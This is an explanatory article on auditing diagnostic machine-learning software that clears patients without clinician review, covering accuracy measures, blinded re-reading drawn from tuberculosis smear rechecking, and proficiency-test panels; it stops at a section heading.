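# Auditing diagnostic machine learning that runs without case-by-case human review

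## Diagnostic software that acts without case-by-case review

Diagnostic software analyses a medical image, such as a photograph of the retina or a chest X-ray, and returns a result: disease, no disease, or an image too poor to judge. Most recent products use machine learning, meaning developers fit the program to a large collection of labelled images instead of writing its rules by hand. Usually a clinician also reads the image and is responsible for the result. In some services, though, a patient whose result is "no disease" gets a letter saying so without any clinician looking at the image.

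Diagnostic software is used autonomously when at least some of its results take effect without a clinician checking that case. A result takes effect when it changes the patient's care, for example by leading to a discharge or referral, or by setting the date of the next appointment. The alternative is case-by-case review, in which a qualified person checks every result before it takes effect.

The word "autonomous" has a narrower meaning than it seems to, referring only to the lack of a human check on each patient. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a paper on deployed eye software, uses it to mean that no physician reviews the image at the point of care, and the output is a referral rather than a final diagnosis. Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM*, the outline of a planned study of skin cancer software, similarly notes that the health service still has oversight and safety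 processes around the decision.

### Three ways of dividing the work

Some services let the software decide both positive and negative cases. One example is LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), from the American company Digital Diagnostics, which tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause loss of sight if it isn't found early. Staff at a primary care practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns a positive or negative result. Nobody at the practice has to interpret the images, so providers who do not normally deal with eye disease can use it, as Digital Diagnostics' *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore* notes. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, and those who test negative wait for their next routine test.

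Other services let the software clear only the negatives. Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme does this with software called iGradingM. According to the evidence review in the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), the software sorts the images first, and human graders then see only those it has classed as diseased or ungradable. A negative result from the software therefore stands until the next screening visit.

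Other diagnostic software is not autonomous because it only advises a clinician, who still reads everything. Chest X-ray software of this kind is due in every hospital trust in England by 2029, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. A British breast screening trial will test whether one specialist with software can replace the usual two for most images, but NHS England promises in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that a specialist will still see every scan. Software can also draft whole reports without acting autonomously. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, described two American devices that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. However, the clinician's reading is not wholly independent of the software, since clinicians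 rely heavily on a model's stated confidence, as Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) observed in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*.

The same diagnostic product can be used in clinical pathways with different levels of human review, so an auditor needs to know the pathway to tell which results nobody checks. DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. A hospital can have a health professional check each of its results. It can instead use what the Southampton Clinical Trials Unit calls the triage pathway, where DERM supports either a discharge or a remote review by a specialist. In what the unit calls the autonomous pathway, a high-risk result may also lead directly to a referral.

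### Uses and their status in 2026

Diabetic eye screening was the first field to use diagnostic software that acts without case-by-case review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised LumineticsCore in April 2018 and a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020. In LumineticsCore's main trial, which covered 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the software detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly classed 90.7 per cent of the others as negative (Babić, Tomić and colleagues, *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, 2026). Scotland and Portugal use software for the first grading, while England, Wales and Northern Ireland still rely on people. As of May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading, but a new review had found some products as good as the first human grader and fit for testing in real services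 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The consultation on that review closed on 3 August.

In 2022, the European Union gave ChestLink, software that analyzes chest X-rays, a CE mark, which certifies that a product meets safety standards. The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* explains that it sends out reports on X-rays with no abnormality and passes the rest to a radiologist. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* suggests that "partial autonomy" is a more accurate label. ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, said at the time that it would also apply to the FDA. A certificate does not settle how a health service may use a product. Behold.ai said it had clearance in 2020 to identify normal chest X-rays, but in 2022 British regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision.

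English hospitals are increasingly using software to assess suspected skin cancer autonomously. One such product, DERM, holds a CE mark in Class III, the class with the strictest scrutiny. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices, allows its use for three years while researchers gather more evidence. The conditions include regular monitoring of DERM's performance and a professional's review for people with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a clinician's second read and to move to autonomous use once they have confidence in their local practice. Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026) counted 25 trusts using DERM in May, and Skin Analytics (2026) announced in October that all 18 trusts in the South East of England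 would start using it from the autumn. However, in a statement carried in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, the British Association of Dermatologists said it wanted some input from a dermatologist for every patient until there was more evidence.

In tuberculosis screening, software reads chest X-rays in places with few radiologists, and a positive result leads to a laboratory test. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted such software as a substitute for a human reader in people aged 15 and over. This is advice to national programmes, and national regulators still license individual products.

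### Measures of accuracy in an imaginary programme

The measures of accuracy are easier to follow with an imaginary programme in which, unlike in any real one, the right answer is known for every patient. The programme examines 100,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 have the disease. The software catches 950 of these and misses 50. It clears 60,000 patients and sends the other 40,000 to a clinician.

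| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: a clinician examines the patient | 950 | 39,050 | 40,000 |
| Negative: the software clears the patient | 50 | 59,950 | 60,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of examined patients who have the target disease, here 1 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software calls positive: 950 out of 1,000, or 95 per cent. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it calls negative: 59,950 out of 99,000, or about 61 per cent. That is poor compared with the figure from LumineticsCore's trial, but it is acceptable for software that only clears negatives, because a clinician will sort out the false alarms. Oxipit writes in *AI autonomy in medical imaging* that ChestLink acts alone only where it is highly certain that an X-ray is normal, and that a radiologist gets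 the doubtful ones. This caution raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The imaginary programme still spares its clinicians 60,000 readings a year.

A cleared case is one that the software labels negative and no clinician then examines. It is a miss if the target disease was present. The miss rate among cleared cases, which statisticians also call the false omission rate, is the number of misses divided by the number of cleared cases. With 50 misses in 60,000 cleared cases, the rate is one in 1,200. The negative predictive value is one minus this rate, or 99.92 per cent.

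The same 50 patients make up 5 per cent of those with the disease and 0.08 per cent of those the program cleared. A maker can truthfully quote either figure, but the smaller one makes the program look better. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, a program that cleared everybody without analysing any images would have a negative predictive value of 99 per cent.

The miss rate among cleared patients also changes with prevalence, even when the software stays the same. NICE says that 6 per cent of urgent skin cancer referrals prove to be cancer. At that prevalence, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the software in the imaginary programme would miss 300 of 6,000 diseased patients and clear about 57,200 people, so about one cleared patient in 190 would be a miss. In its publicity, Skin Analytics claims that DERM is right 99.5 per cent of the time when it rules out skin cancer. If that is a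 negative predictive value, one cleared patient in 200 has a cancer, and readers cannot calculate the sensitivity without also knowing the prevalence and how many patients the software clears.

All of these measures depend on a reference standard, the evidence that an audit treats as the right answer, such as a biopsy, patient follow-up or an expert panel's verdict. The choice of standard can bias the result. The largest study in the UK National Screening Committee review covered 202,886 screening visits in North East London, and its reference standard favoured the human first grader, against whom the researchers were comparing the software. Auditors also have to define the target disease. Clearing a patient with mild retinopathy is an error if the target is any retinopathy, but not if it is disease that needs a referral.

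### Why unchecked negatives are the hard part

When the software raises a false alarm, a clinician examines the patient, finds no disease and records that. The patient has had a fright and a wasted appointment, but the programme has a record of the error. When the software misses disease, the patient goes home without being examined, so there is nothing to record. The first sign of trouble may come at the next screening visit (one or two years away in British diabetic eye screening) or when the patient returns ill. According to NHS England, patients whom DERM clears are advised to keep watching the lesion and to seek help if it changes. In effect, this relies on patients to notice signs of a disease the software missed.

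The imaginary programme's ordinary records would fill in only part of the table. They would show that the software sent 40,000 patients on, that clinicians confirmed disease in 950 of them, and that 60,000 went home. They would not show that 50 of those sent home had the disease and 59,950 did not, so the programme could not calculate sensitivity, specificity or the miss rate. The records would look the same if 1,150 patients had been ill and the software had missed 200 of them. If confirmed cases fell from 950 one year to 800 the next, the software might have got worse, or fewer patients might have had the disease.

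*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on training retinal software, describes taking the clinician out of the loop as an engineering trade-off that increases throughput and access but deprives the system of continual feedback. Clinical results illustrate this trade-off. Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues followed 8,391 patients on an autonomous skin cancer pathway and found that false negatives were rare and that no adverse outcomes appeared "within available follow-up", according to HealthDay's *EADV* (2026). How reassuring this is depends on how long the follow-up was and how many of the discharged patients it reached.

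Negative results from human readers can also go unchecked. In England's diabetic eye screening, a second grader checks a random 10 per cent of the images that the first grader called normal, so most normal results depend on one person's reading. A grader who consistently makes the same error affects only their own patients, but software with the same fault can repeat it in every similar case at every site that uses it.

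### Validation before deployment and audit after it

Before a product reaches patients, its makers and buyers validate it by running it on cases with a reference standard to check whether it is accurate enough to use. Testing software on the data used to build it can greatly overstate its accuracy, so the UK National Screening Committee review prefers external validation, on independent images from other sites. Oxipit describes further steps at each hospital, where ChestLink first analyses old X-rays that radiologists have already reported, then runs in a "shadow mode" alongside the radiologist, and only after that works alone.

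An audit measures how often the software is wrong now, on the service's own patients, which even a well-conducted validation study cannot do. Babić and colleagues report that specificity tends to be lower in working services than in validation studies, which they attribute to differences in image quality and patients. Makers also update most retinal products regularly. Shadow mode ends when autonomous use starts and the radiologist stops reading the negatives. Yet most deployed radiology software lacks robust performance monitoring, according to Fang and colleagues.

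Auditors can use three designs. In blinded re-reading, a second reader examines a sample of routine cases without knowing the first result. In a panel test, also called proficiency testing, the organiser runs the software on a set of cases whose answers the organiser already knows. In a disagreement audit, or discordance audit, investigators examine the cases in which the software's result conflicts with another source, such as a later biopsy.

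## Blinded re-reading of routine cases

In blinded re-reading, a second reader reads cases again, and an auditor counts how often the second result differs from the first. The cases must come from routine work, the second reader must not know the first result, and the reader under audit, whether a technician or a program, must have no influence over which cases the auditor picks.

Tuberculosis laboratories have the most developed version of this design. A technician smears a patient's sputum on a glass slide, stains it so that tuberculosis bacilli show up red, and looks for them under a microscope. The result is negative, scanty (one to nine bacilli in 100 fields of view) or positive on a scale from 1+ to 3+. A patient with a wrongly negative result may go untreated and infect others. Without an audit, nobody looks at a negative slide again, so these slides closely resemble the cases that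 diagnostic software clears.

### What goes wrong without each requirement

An audit that uses specially prepared cases measures what a reader can do under test conditions. Technicians who know that a slide is a test may spend far longer on it than on a patient's slide, according to international guidelines that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Association of Public Health Laboratories published in 2002 with several tuberculosis organisations. Software cannot make an extra effort, but prepared images may be sharper than those taken in a busy clinic and may come from different kinds of patients.

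If the laboratory chooses the cases, it can send the slides it is surest of and leave out the ones it read in a hurry. Selection can also be biased without any intent to cheat. A technician who throws away badly stained slides because they look useless removes the slides on which errors are most likely.

*Quality control of smear microscopy for acid-fast bacilli* (Nguyen, Wells and colleagues, 1999) tested the third requirement, blinding, with six technicians in southern Vietnam whose normal duties included checking other laboratories' slides. Each technician read 125 slides from each of three sets, for which a reference laboratory had already established the correct results. One set came with a log of the correct results. Another came with a log that was correct except that it listed 61 weakly positive slides as negative. The third came with no results. The technicians missed 9 of 311 positive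 slides (2.9 per cent) when they had the correct results and 57 of 305 (18.7 per cent) when they had none.

The false labels also affected the technicians, who accepted 24 of the 61 mislabelled slides as negative but missed only 6 of the 61 weak positives in the correctly labelled set. The experiment shows that a checker who can see the first result tends to repeat it, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a case for blinding, but the technicians missed an even larger share of weak positives, 34 of 63, when the slides had no labels. The experiment therefore does not show that hiding the first result helps a checker find more missed disease.

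Results from the reference laboratory itself support the same conclusion. When its staff checked 2,250 district slides with the districts' results visible, they found no errors. When they read the same slides blind, they found bacilli in 13 of the 1,354 that the districts had called negative. Extra effort may explain some of that gain, because the staff also restained the slides for the blinded reading and searched up to 300 fields before calling one negative.

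Blinded checkers, who cannot see the first result, make more mistakes of their own, so an audit needs a way to distinguish these from the laboratory's mistakes.

### Rechecking tuberculosis smears

The older practice was to recheck every positive slide and a tenth of the negatives. CDC and APHL abandoned it because it burdened busy laboratories and yielded too few slides from small ones. It also put most of the effort into finding false positives, which Nguyen and colleagues trace to a time when tuberculosis drugs were in short supply. The 2002 procedure instead starts with a sample of all the slides.

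The laboratory keeps every slide in the order of its register, with no result written on the glass. Once a quarter a supervisor visits to draw a sample, whose size the national programme has fixed in advance from statistical tables. If the laboratory has processed 250 slides since the last visit and the audit needs 24, the supervisor takes every tenth. The supervisor always chooses from the register, never from the slide box, though technicians may fetch the chosen slides. A later operating procedure, Stop TB Partnership's *Rechecking acid-fast bacilli smears for external quality assessment*, also makes the starting point random, for instance by taking the last digit of a banknote's serial number. If a slide is missing, the supervisor takes the next one in the register and records the substitution. Many missing slides are also a finding, since they may mean that technicians destroy poor slides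 or never read them.

The sample includes positive and negative slides in the proportions in which they occur. The positives are there mainly to preserve blinding. If a batch contained only negatives, the checker would know every first result before examining the slides. CDC and APHL acknowledge that the sample contains too few positives to measure specificity. If a sample contains no positives, Stop TB Partnership tells the supervisor to add the first one or two from the register.

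The slides then go to a first controller, usually at a larger laboratory, with a list of slide numbers but no results. The controller uses the same technique as the original laboratory and searches the number of fields that national rules prescribe for routine work. A longer search would find bacilli that even a careful technician following the rules would have missed.

A coordinator compares the two sets of results. If they agree, both count as correct, so a miss by both the technician and the controller goes undetected. If they conflict, the slide goes to a second controller. CDC and APHL expect conflicts in 5 to 10 per cent of the sample even when both laboratories do reasonably good work.

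The second controller sees both results, because finding a few bacilli or confidently ruling them out takes a long search. However, the second controller must not know which result came from the laboratory. To conceal this, Stop TB Partnership has the coordinator put the laboratory's result in the first column of the list of conflicts for some laboratories and in the second column for others. If one reader saw scanty bacilli and the other saw none, the second controller examines five lengths of the smear before declaring it negative. The second controller's verdict is final and can go against either the first controller or the laboratory.

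Next the coordinator classifies the errors. Calling a slide negative when the final result is 1+ or higher is a high false negative, a major error. Missing scanty bacilli is a low false negative, a minor error. False positives are divided the same way, and a difference of more than one grade between two positive readings is also a minor error. The distinction reflects the limits of the test more than the danger to the patient. Bacilli are spread unevenly in sputum, so two competent people who search different fields can get different results. According to CDC and APHL, agreement should be close to 95 per cent on strongly positive slides but may be as low as 30 to 50 per cent on scanty ones.

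For this reason, a supervisor who finds a single error looks at the type of error, earlier results and conditions in the laboratory, rather than concluding from that error alone that the laboratory performs poorly. Frequent high false negatives may come from overwork, a weak stain or a bad microscope. An isolated high false positive is often a clerical error.

Finally, the supervisor takes the disputed slides back to the laboratory. The technician can look at the bacilli they missed or point to what they took for bacilli, and sometimes the technician is right. A full assessment requires the whole year's sample, but very poor results after one quarter lead to an immediate visit.

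Blinded re-reading is used to assess a laboratory's performance, not to confirm individual diagnoses. In a laboratory that reads 1,000 slides a year, the auditors may re-read fewer than 100, so the sample will miss most patients with a wrong result. Patients benefit later and indirectly, when somebody replaces a faulty stain or microscope.

Even good readers disagree about scanty slides. If a large collection of slides from several laboratories produces no conflicts at all, CDC and APHL regard that as a strong sign that the blinding failed and the controllers knew the first results.

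### Mexico's two rechecking schemes

In Mexico in the late 1990s, local laboratories sent all their positive slides and a tenth of their negatives to a state laboratory, where the checker usually knew the first result. Martinez-Guarneros, Balandrano-Campos and colleagues (2003), in *Implementation of proficiency testing in conjunction with a rechecking system*, examined the records for 1998 and found that only 109 of the 303 laboratories with complete data had reported any error. They suspected that the choice of slides was biased and that checkers lacked incentive when slides arrived already labelled. They also thought that some laboratories might have sent no slides because they feared the consequences.

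The pilot that followed ran for a year in two states. Staff from the national tuberculosis laboratory visited the local laboratories every quarter and drew random samples themselves. State laboratories rechecked the slides blind, and the national laboratory settled the conflicts. WHO's *External Quality Assessment*, a set of training materials, compares the results with those of the old scheme:

| Scheme | Sensitivity, state A | Sensitivity, state B | Specificity, state A | Specificity, state B |
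|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scheme, 1998: first result visible, slides not drawn at random | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Pilot, 2002: first result hidden, slides drawn at random | 86.7% | 84.7% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

State A appeared to miss 3 positive slides in 1,000 under the old scheme, but missed 133 in 1,000 under the new one. Specificity hardly changed, which suggests that the errors the old scheme failed to detect were mostly false negatives.

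Blinding may not explain the whole difference, because the pilot also changed how slides were selected and took place four years later. The old scheme's method of calculation may also have overstated the laboratories' sensitivity. In the national data for 1998, the checkers confirmed 9,569 positive slides and found another 193 positives among the 29,222 negatives they re-read, from which Martinez-Guarneros and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 98.0 per cent. But the checkers had seen all the positives and only about a tenth of the negatives. Scaled up to all the negatives, the 193 become roughly 1,930, and sensitivity falls to about 83 per cent. If the 1998 figures for the two states have the same flaw, the corrected values would be about 97 and 90 per cent. Both are still higher than the results of the blinded pilot, though by a much smaller margin in state B.

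An auditor of software could easily make the same mistake. In the imaginary programme described earlier, clinicians examine all 40,000 patients whom the software calls positive and find disease in 950. Suppose an auditor re-reads 6,000 of the 60,000 cleared cases and finds five misses. Dividing 950 by 955 gives a sensitivity of 99.5 per cent. But the auditor re-read only a tenth of the cleared cases, so the five misses represent 50, and the true sensitivity is 950 divided by 1,000, or 95 per cent.

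### A decade of rechecking in Uganda

Uganda routinely uses blinded rechecking nationwide, and supervisors aim to draw ten slides from each laboratory every quarter. Nsawotebba, Ibanda and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program*, analysed the records from 2008 to 2017, when the scheme grew from 660 to 1,405 laboratories and rechecked 278,977 slides. In the 660 laboratories that took part throughout, the false-negative rate fell from 2.9 to 0.7 per cent and the false-positive rate from 12.8 to 8.6 per cent. Across all laboratories, sensitivity rose from 90 to 93 per cent and specificity from 97 to 99 per cent.

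The scheme may be effective, as Nsawotebba and colleagues conclude, but Uganda also retrained staff and replaced microscopes over the same years, and the study had no comparison group of laboratories outside the scheme. The study gives better evidence of feasibility, since a country with few resources kept a blinded audit going for ten years and could track its error rates from year to year. In Ethiopia, Melese, Jerene and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralization of Acid Fast Bacilli(AFB) External Quality Assurance Using Blind Rechecking*, likewise found that smaller centres could take over the work from a few regional laboratories. Among the first facilities to join, the proportion without any errors rose from 77.9 to 90.5 per cent.

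### Cervical smears and radiology peer review

Other fields use second readings that meet only some of the three requirements. US federal rules require laboratories to rescreen at least 10 per cent of the cervical smears they have called negative. A cervical smear is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb, examined for early signs of cancer. The laboratory selects some of these smears at random and others because the woman is at higher than average risk. It must finish rescreening before it reports those results, so unlike in tuberculosis rechecking, it can correct a miss before the woman gets her result. But the second reader knows that the first reader called every smear in the batch negative, and the laboratory is checking its own work. The fixed percentage also has the drawback that led CDC and APHL to drop the 10 per cent rule for sputum. A laboratory with 500 negatives a year rescreens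 50, which is too few to reveal much, while one with 50,000 has to rescreen 5,000.

RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review programme, departs further from this design. When radiologists compare a new scan with an older one from the same patient, they also score how far they agree with the earlier report. This adds very little work, because they would have looked at the old scan anyway. However, the reviewer can see the first report and often knows the colleague who wrote it. Given the results of the Vietnamese experiment, a high rate of agreement under these conditions is not very reassuring.

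Case selection is also a problem. Only patients who return for another scan can enter the review, and a tumour on the new scan may make a faint shadow on the old one look obvious. Autonomous software would make the selection problem worse, because patients who get a "no disease" letter have less reason to return, and the review would miss those who don't.

### Random and targeted review

Some auditors prefer to review cases where they expect errors rather than a random sample. Raab, Grzybicki and colleagues (2008) compared the two approaches in *Effectiveness of random and focused review in detecting surgical pathology error*. Random review of 7,444 cases found errors in 195 (2.6 per cent), while focused review of 380 cases found errors in 50 (13.2 per cent). The relative gap was wider for major errors, at 0.36 per cent for random review and 3.2 per cent for focused review.

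The focused review found five times as many errors per case reviewed. This makes the approach appealing for finding and fixing faults, especially in software that clears patients with a low miss rate. A random sample of 1,000 cleared cases from the hypothetical programme would contain less than one miss on average, whereas reviewing patients with poor images or a high-risk history might find several.

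But a targeted sample does not show how often the software is wrong overall, and the 13.2 per cent applies only to the selected cases. To estimate the overall rate, an auditor can sample risky groups more heavily, record each case's chance of selection, and weight the results to represent the whole service. Targeting also depends on the auditor's idea of where errors lie, so it may miss a fault that nobody suspects, such as one affecting a new model of camera. Looking for such faults requires at least some cases drawn at random from the whole service.

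### What the design requires for software

Smear rechecking relies on stored slides. *External quality assessment of AFB smear microscopy performances and its associated factors* covers 33 health facilities in Addis Ababa, but 19 of them had stored no slides, so the researchers could recheck the work of only 14.

For software, the equivalent of the slide box is an archive of every input exactly as the software received it, including any details it used, such as the patient's age. A hospital system may shrink or compress a photograph before the software analyses it, but file the original. A second reader who works from the original may find disease that was invisible in the smaller file. The case still counts as a miss, but the fault lies in the transfer of the image, and a better model would not fix it. An auditor with both files can distinguish this kind of miss from an error by the model.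 Tuberculosis auditors have a similar problem, since stained slides fade in heat and sunlight and a correct positive can later look like a false one.

The second reader must not see the software's output. It may appear as a mark on the image, in the file name or in the patient's record, and a reader using the hospital's usual system could see it by accident. Even if the files don't show the output, a reader can infer it when the sample contains only cleared cases. Adding cases that the software called positive makes the output harder to infer, but only about one in 42 of those patients in the imaginary programme has the disease, so disease would still be rare in the sample. The auditor may therefore want to add a few cases in which clinicians have confirmed disease, and leave them out when calculating the miss rate.

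The software's maker or the hospital might supply an incomplete list of cases for sampling, even though the software cannot discard unfavorable slides. The person who draws the sample needs the full record of patients examined and should work for neither the maker nor the hospital.

That record should also show the software version and settings that produced each result. A smear audit adds up four quarterly samples on the assumption that the laboratory stays much the same all year, but software can change overnight. Suppose the imaginary programme installs an update at midyear, and 10 of its 50 misses fall in the first 30,000 cleared cases and 40 in the second 30,000. The miss rate for the year is still one in 1,200, but the old version missed one in 3,000 and the new version misses one in 750.

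Images that the software rejected as unreadable should also be in the sample. If the auditor leaves them out, a product can look more accurate by rejecting more patients, and nobody will notice if most of the rejections come from one clinic or one group of patients. For a similar reason, the Stop TB Partnership has controllers report damaged or unidentifiable slides as exclusions. The second reader should also be able to mark an image "unreadable". If the software cleared a patient based on an image that a specialist cannot read, the result had no sound basis, even if the patient turns out to be healthy.

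Even with a perfect archive, the second reader can see only what the image shows. A photograph of the retina may leave out the damaged area, and an early skin cancer may look like a harmless mole to both the software and a dermatologist. The software and the second reader will then both call the case negative, and the audit will record agreement. Blinded re-reading can find errors that a competent person would have avoided with the same image. An auditor needs other evidence, such as a biopsy or the patient's later history, to find disease that the image does not show.

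## Testing on panels of known cases

A panel test, or proficiency test, uses cases whose answers the organiser already knows. Those answers can come from a biopsy or the patient's later history, so a panel can include disease that a second reader would not find in the image. A panel can also include a much higher proportion of patients with the disease than a clinic sees. In the imaginary programme, where 1 per cent of patients are ill, an auditor would have to follow about 20,000 patients to find the 200 with the disease that an organiser could put in a panel from the start.

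An auditor who tests on a panel of known cases gives up looking at routine work. A panel score is more informative when the panel closely resembles that work.

### Building a panel

Confirmed disease is easiest to find where a clinician or a program has already detected it, so a panel of such cases leaves out the hardest ones. To include some of those, the organiser can look for patients whose disease was found only after a negative result. The organiser should not use the results of the software under test to choose cases. If a panel contains only cases that an old version missed, the old version scores zero on it and a new version can only match or beat that score.

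Next the organiser establishes the correct answers. For tuberculosis smears, this is done partly by controlling how the slides are made, as Central TB Division's *Guidelines for Quality Assurance of smear microscopy for diagnosing tuberculosis* (2005) describe for India. The reference laboratory makes batches of slides with a known, uniform quantity of bacilli, and different technicians stain and read six slides from each batch before the laboratory sends out the rest. If most of the people tested get the same slide wrong, the laboratory excludes that slide and investigates how it was made.

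With digital images, every participant gets an identical file, but the organiser still needs a reference standard. If that standard comes from a group of experts, the test can't measure accuracy beyond theirs, so a program that detects a faint lesion they all overlooked loses a mark. If the experts disagree, the organiser usually drops the case, which is fair to the participants but makes the panel easier than the clinic, where borderline cases are common.

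The mix of disease and difficulty also affects the results. If the imaginary programme's software, with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of about 61 per cent, were tested on a panel of 40 diseased and 50 disease-free cases, it would miss 2 of the diseased cases and correctly clear about 30 of the others. About one in 16 cleared cases would therefore be a miss, compared with one in 1,200 in the service. To estimate the service's miss rate among cleared cases from a panel, an auditor has to combine the sensitivity and specificity with the prevalence in the service, assuming that the panel cases are about as difficult as the service's own.

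US law requires clinical laboratories to take regular proficiency tests, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Mycology* (2011) sets the pass mark for identifying fungi at 80 per cent. According to the Wadsworth Center's *Critique January 2011* (2011), New York's state laboratory takes off 20 points for each wrong answer when a specimen has only one result to report, so a laboratory can make one such error and still pass, but not two. A laboratory that fails two out of three consecutive tests may have to stop testing patients.

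Five specimens are too few to separate good laboratories from bad ones reliably. A laboratory that gets 30 per cent of specimens wrong would pass about half the time, and one that gets 10 per cent wrong would fail about one test in twelve. Requiring two failures before acting helps protect the better laboratory from bad luck, but it also delays action against the worse one.

Pass rates also tend to rise over the years, for reasons that are hard to separate. Among people who examine cervical smears in the United States, 9 per cent failed their first attempt at the annual test in 2005 and 2.3 per cent in 2023, according to CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results*. Examinees may have become better at finding abnormal cells or better at taking the test, or the weakest may have left. *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001) reviews studies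 from other laboratory fields, which attributed improvements mainly to the education that came with the tests and to poor laboratories dropping out. Westgard, a website on laboratory quality, quotes a review that found no single study proving that participation reduces errors on patients' samples.

### The Scottish eye-screening scheme

*External quality assurance for image grading in the Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Goatman, Philip and colleagues, 2012) describes in detail the panel that Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme built for its human graders. A senior grader already checked 500 images per grader each year, but because the checker was local, a whole centre's grading could drift from that of other centres without anyone noticing.

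A clinician who did not have to take the test chose 100 images from one region. Graders saw them in random order on a website that closely copied the national screening software, and had three weeks to finish. The organisers based the correct answers on the results of the 15 most senior graders, who worked independently, and required at least two-thirds of them to agree on whether a patient needed referral. They dropped 10 images that did not reach this level of agreement. Of the remaining 90, 40 were referral cases, about ten times the share in routine screening. Those 40 included three images too poor to assess.

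The organisers ran the panel in autumn 2008 and again, with the same 100 images, in spring 2010:

| | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Graders who finished | 64 (71%) | 84 (93%) |
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest | 60.0–100% | 62.5–100% |
| Median sensitivity | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Specificity, lowest to highest | 34–98% | 54–100% |

The typical grader missed 3 of the 40 referable images, while the weakest missed 16 in the first round and 15 in the second. All the graders were also grading real patients. Seniority made no significant difference to sensitivity, though the most junior graders raised more false alarms. The senior graders' scores deserve some caution because Goatman and colleagues measured them against a consensus that the senior graders had helped to form.

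In the first round, one centre also had a sensitivity of 72 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent. Its graders had a high threshold for calling anything abnormal, and they never wrongly rejected an image as too poor to read. The senior graders then met to review the disputed images and issued guidance, including on how to tell a tiny bulge in a blood vessel from a small bleed. In 2010 the centre's sensitivity was 91 per cent, and the centres no longer differed significantly.

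Goatman and colleagues attribute the closer agreement to education, and it probably helped. But the guidance came from discussing the same images that the graders saw again, and the centre with the lowest score in one round will tend to do better in the next by chance alone. A second panel of new images would have distinguished better grading from familiarity with the test.

### Disguised and declared samples

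Participants in a declared test know they are being tested. In a disguised test, the organiser sends the same kind of sample under a fictitious patient's name, and the laboratory handles it as routine work. The difference between the two scores shows how much the declared test overstates the laboratory's routine performance.

In the 1970s, laboratories could perform far better on samples they knew were tests than on samples disguised as routine work. In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples* (LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues, 1977), hospitals and methadone centres sent urine containing drugs to their usual laboratories as if it came from patients. The same laboratories received identical samples by post as a declared test. According to Peterson and Gaensslen, the laboratories found a larger share of the drugs in the declared samples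 in every comparison. Later studies found smaller gaps, though not everywhere. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent disguised and declared portions of the same blood to up to 42 laboratories and found a clear difference.

| Test | Correct or acceptable, disguised | Correct or acceptable, declared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in urine, 1973–1980 | 36–60% | 100% | Peterson and Gaensslen |
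| Drugs in urine, 1987 (declared) and 1989 (disguised) | 97% | 99.2% | Peterson and Gaensslen |
| HIV, US Army programme, 1988 | 99.6% | 100% | Peterson and Gaensslen |
| Lead in blood, published 2001 | 82.3% | 95.5% | Parsons and colleagues |

Parsons and colleagues thought most of the differences in their study were too small to matter to patients. Even so, 7 of the 22 laboratories in the first phase would have failed on the disguised samples while passing on the declared ones. Peterson and Gaensslen suggest that the gap narrowed elsewhere because technology improved and standards rose, and warn that some of the later studies may have been too small to detect a gap.

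Extra care is the obvious explanation. A laboratory may recalibrate its instruments before a declared test, or analyse the sample several times and report the average, though it would analyse a patient's sample only once. With software, the extra care can come from the people who run it. A clinic that knows a case is a test may retake a blurred photograph, and the software's maker may run the panel on a carefully configured server that isn't used for patients' images.

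Laboratories may also do better on declared tests because the samples are easier to identify, an explanation that applies directly to software. Reilly (1999), in *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing*, compared how well New York laboratories identified fungi in declared tests and in patients' specimens. Error rates were similar for the common yeast *Candida albicans*, but for several other fungi they were significantly higher in the patients' specimens. Part of the reason may be that the declared tests used ideal examples grown in the best conditions. Unusually sharp photographs would raise a program's test score in the same way.

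Disguised samples also test the steps before and after the analysis. In several studies that Peterson and Gaensslen reviewed, the analysis was accurate, and the disguised samples were most useful for finding lost reports, mixed-up specimens and tests the laboratory had never done. For autonomous software, a disguised case could show whether a positive result leads to an appointment.

### Mammography test scores and clinical results

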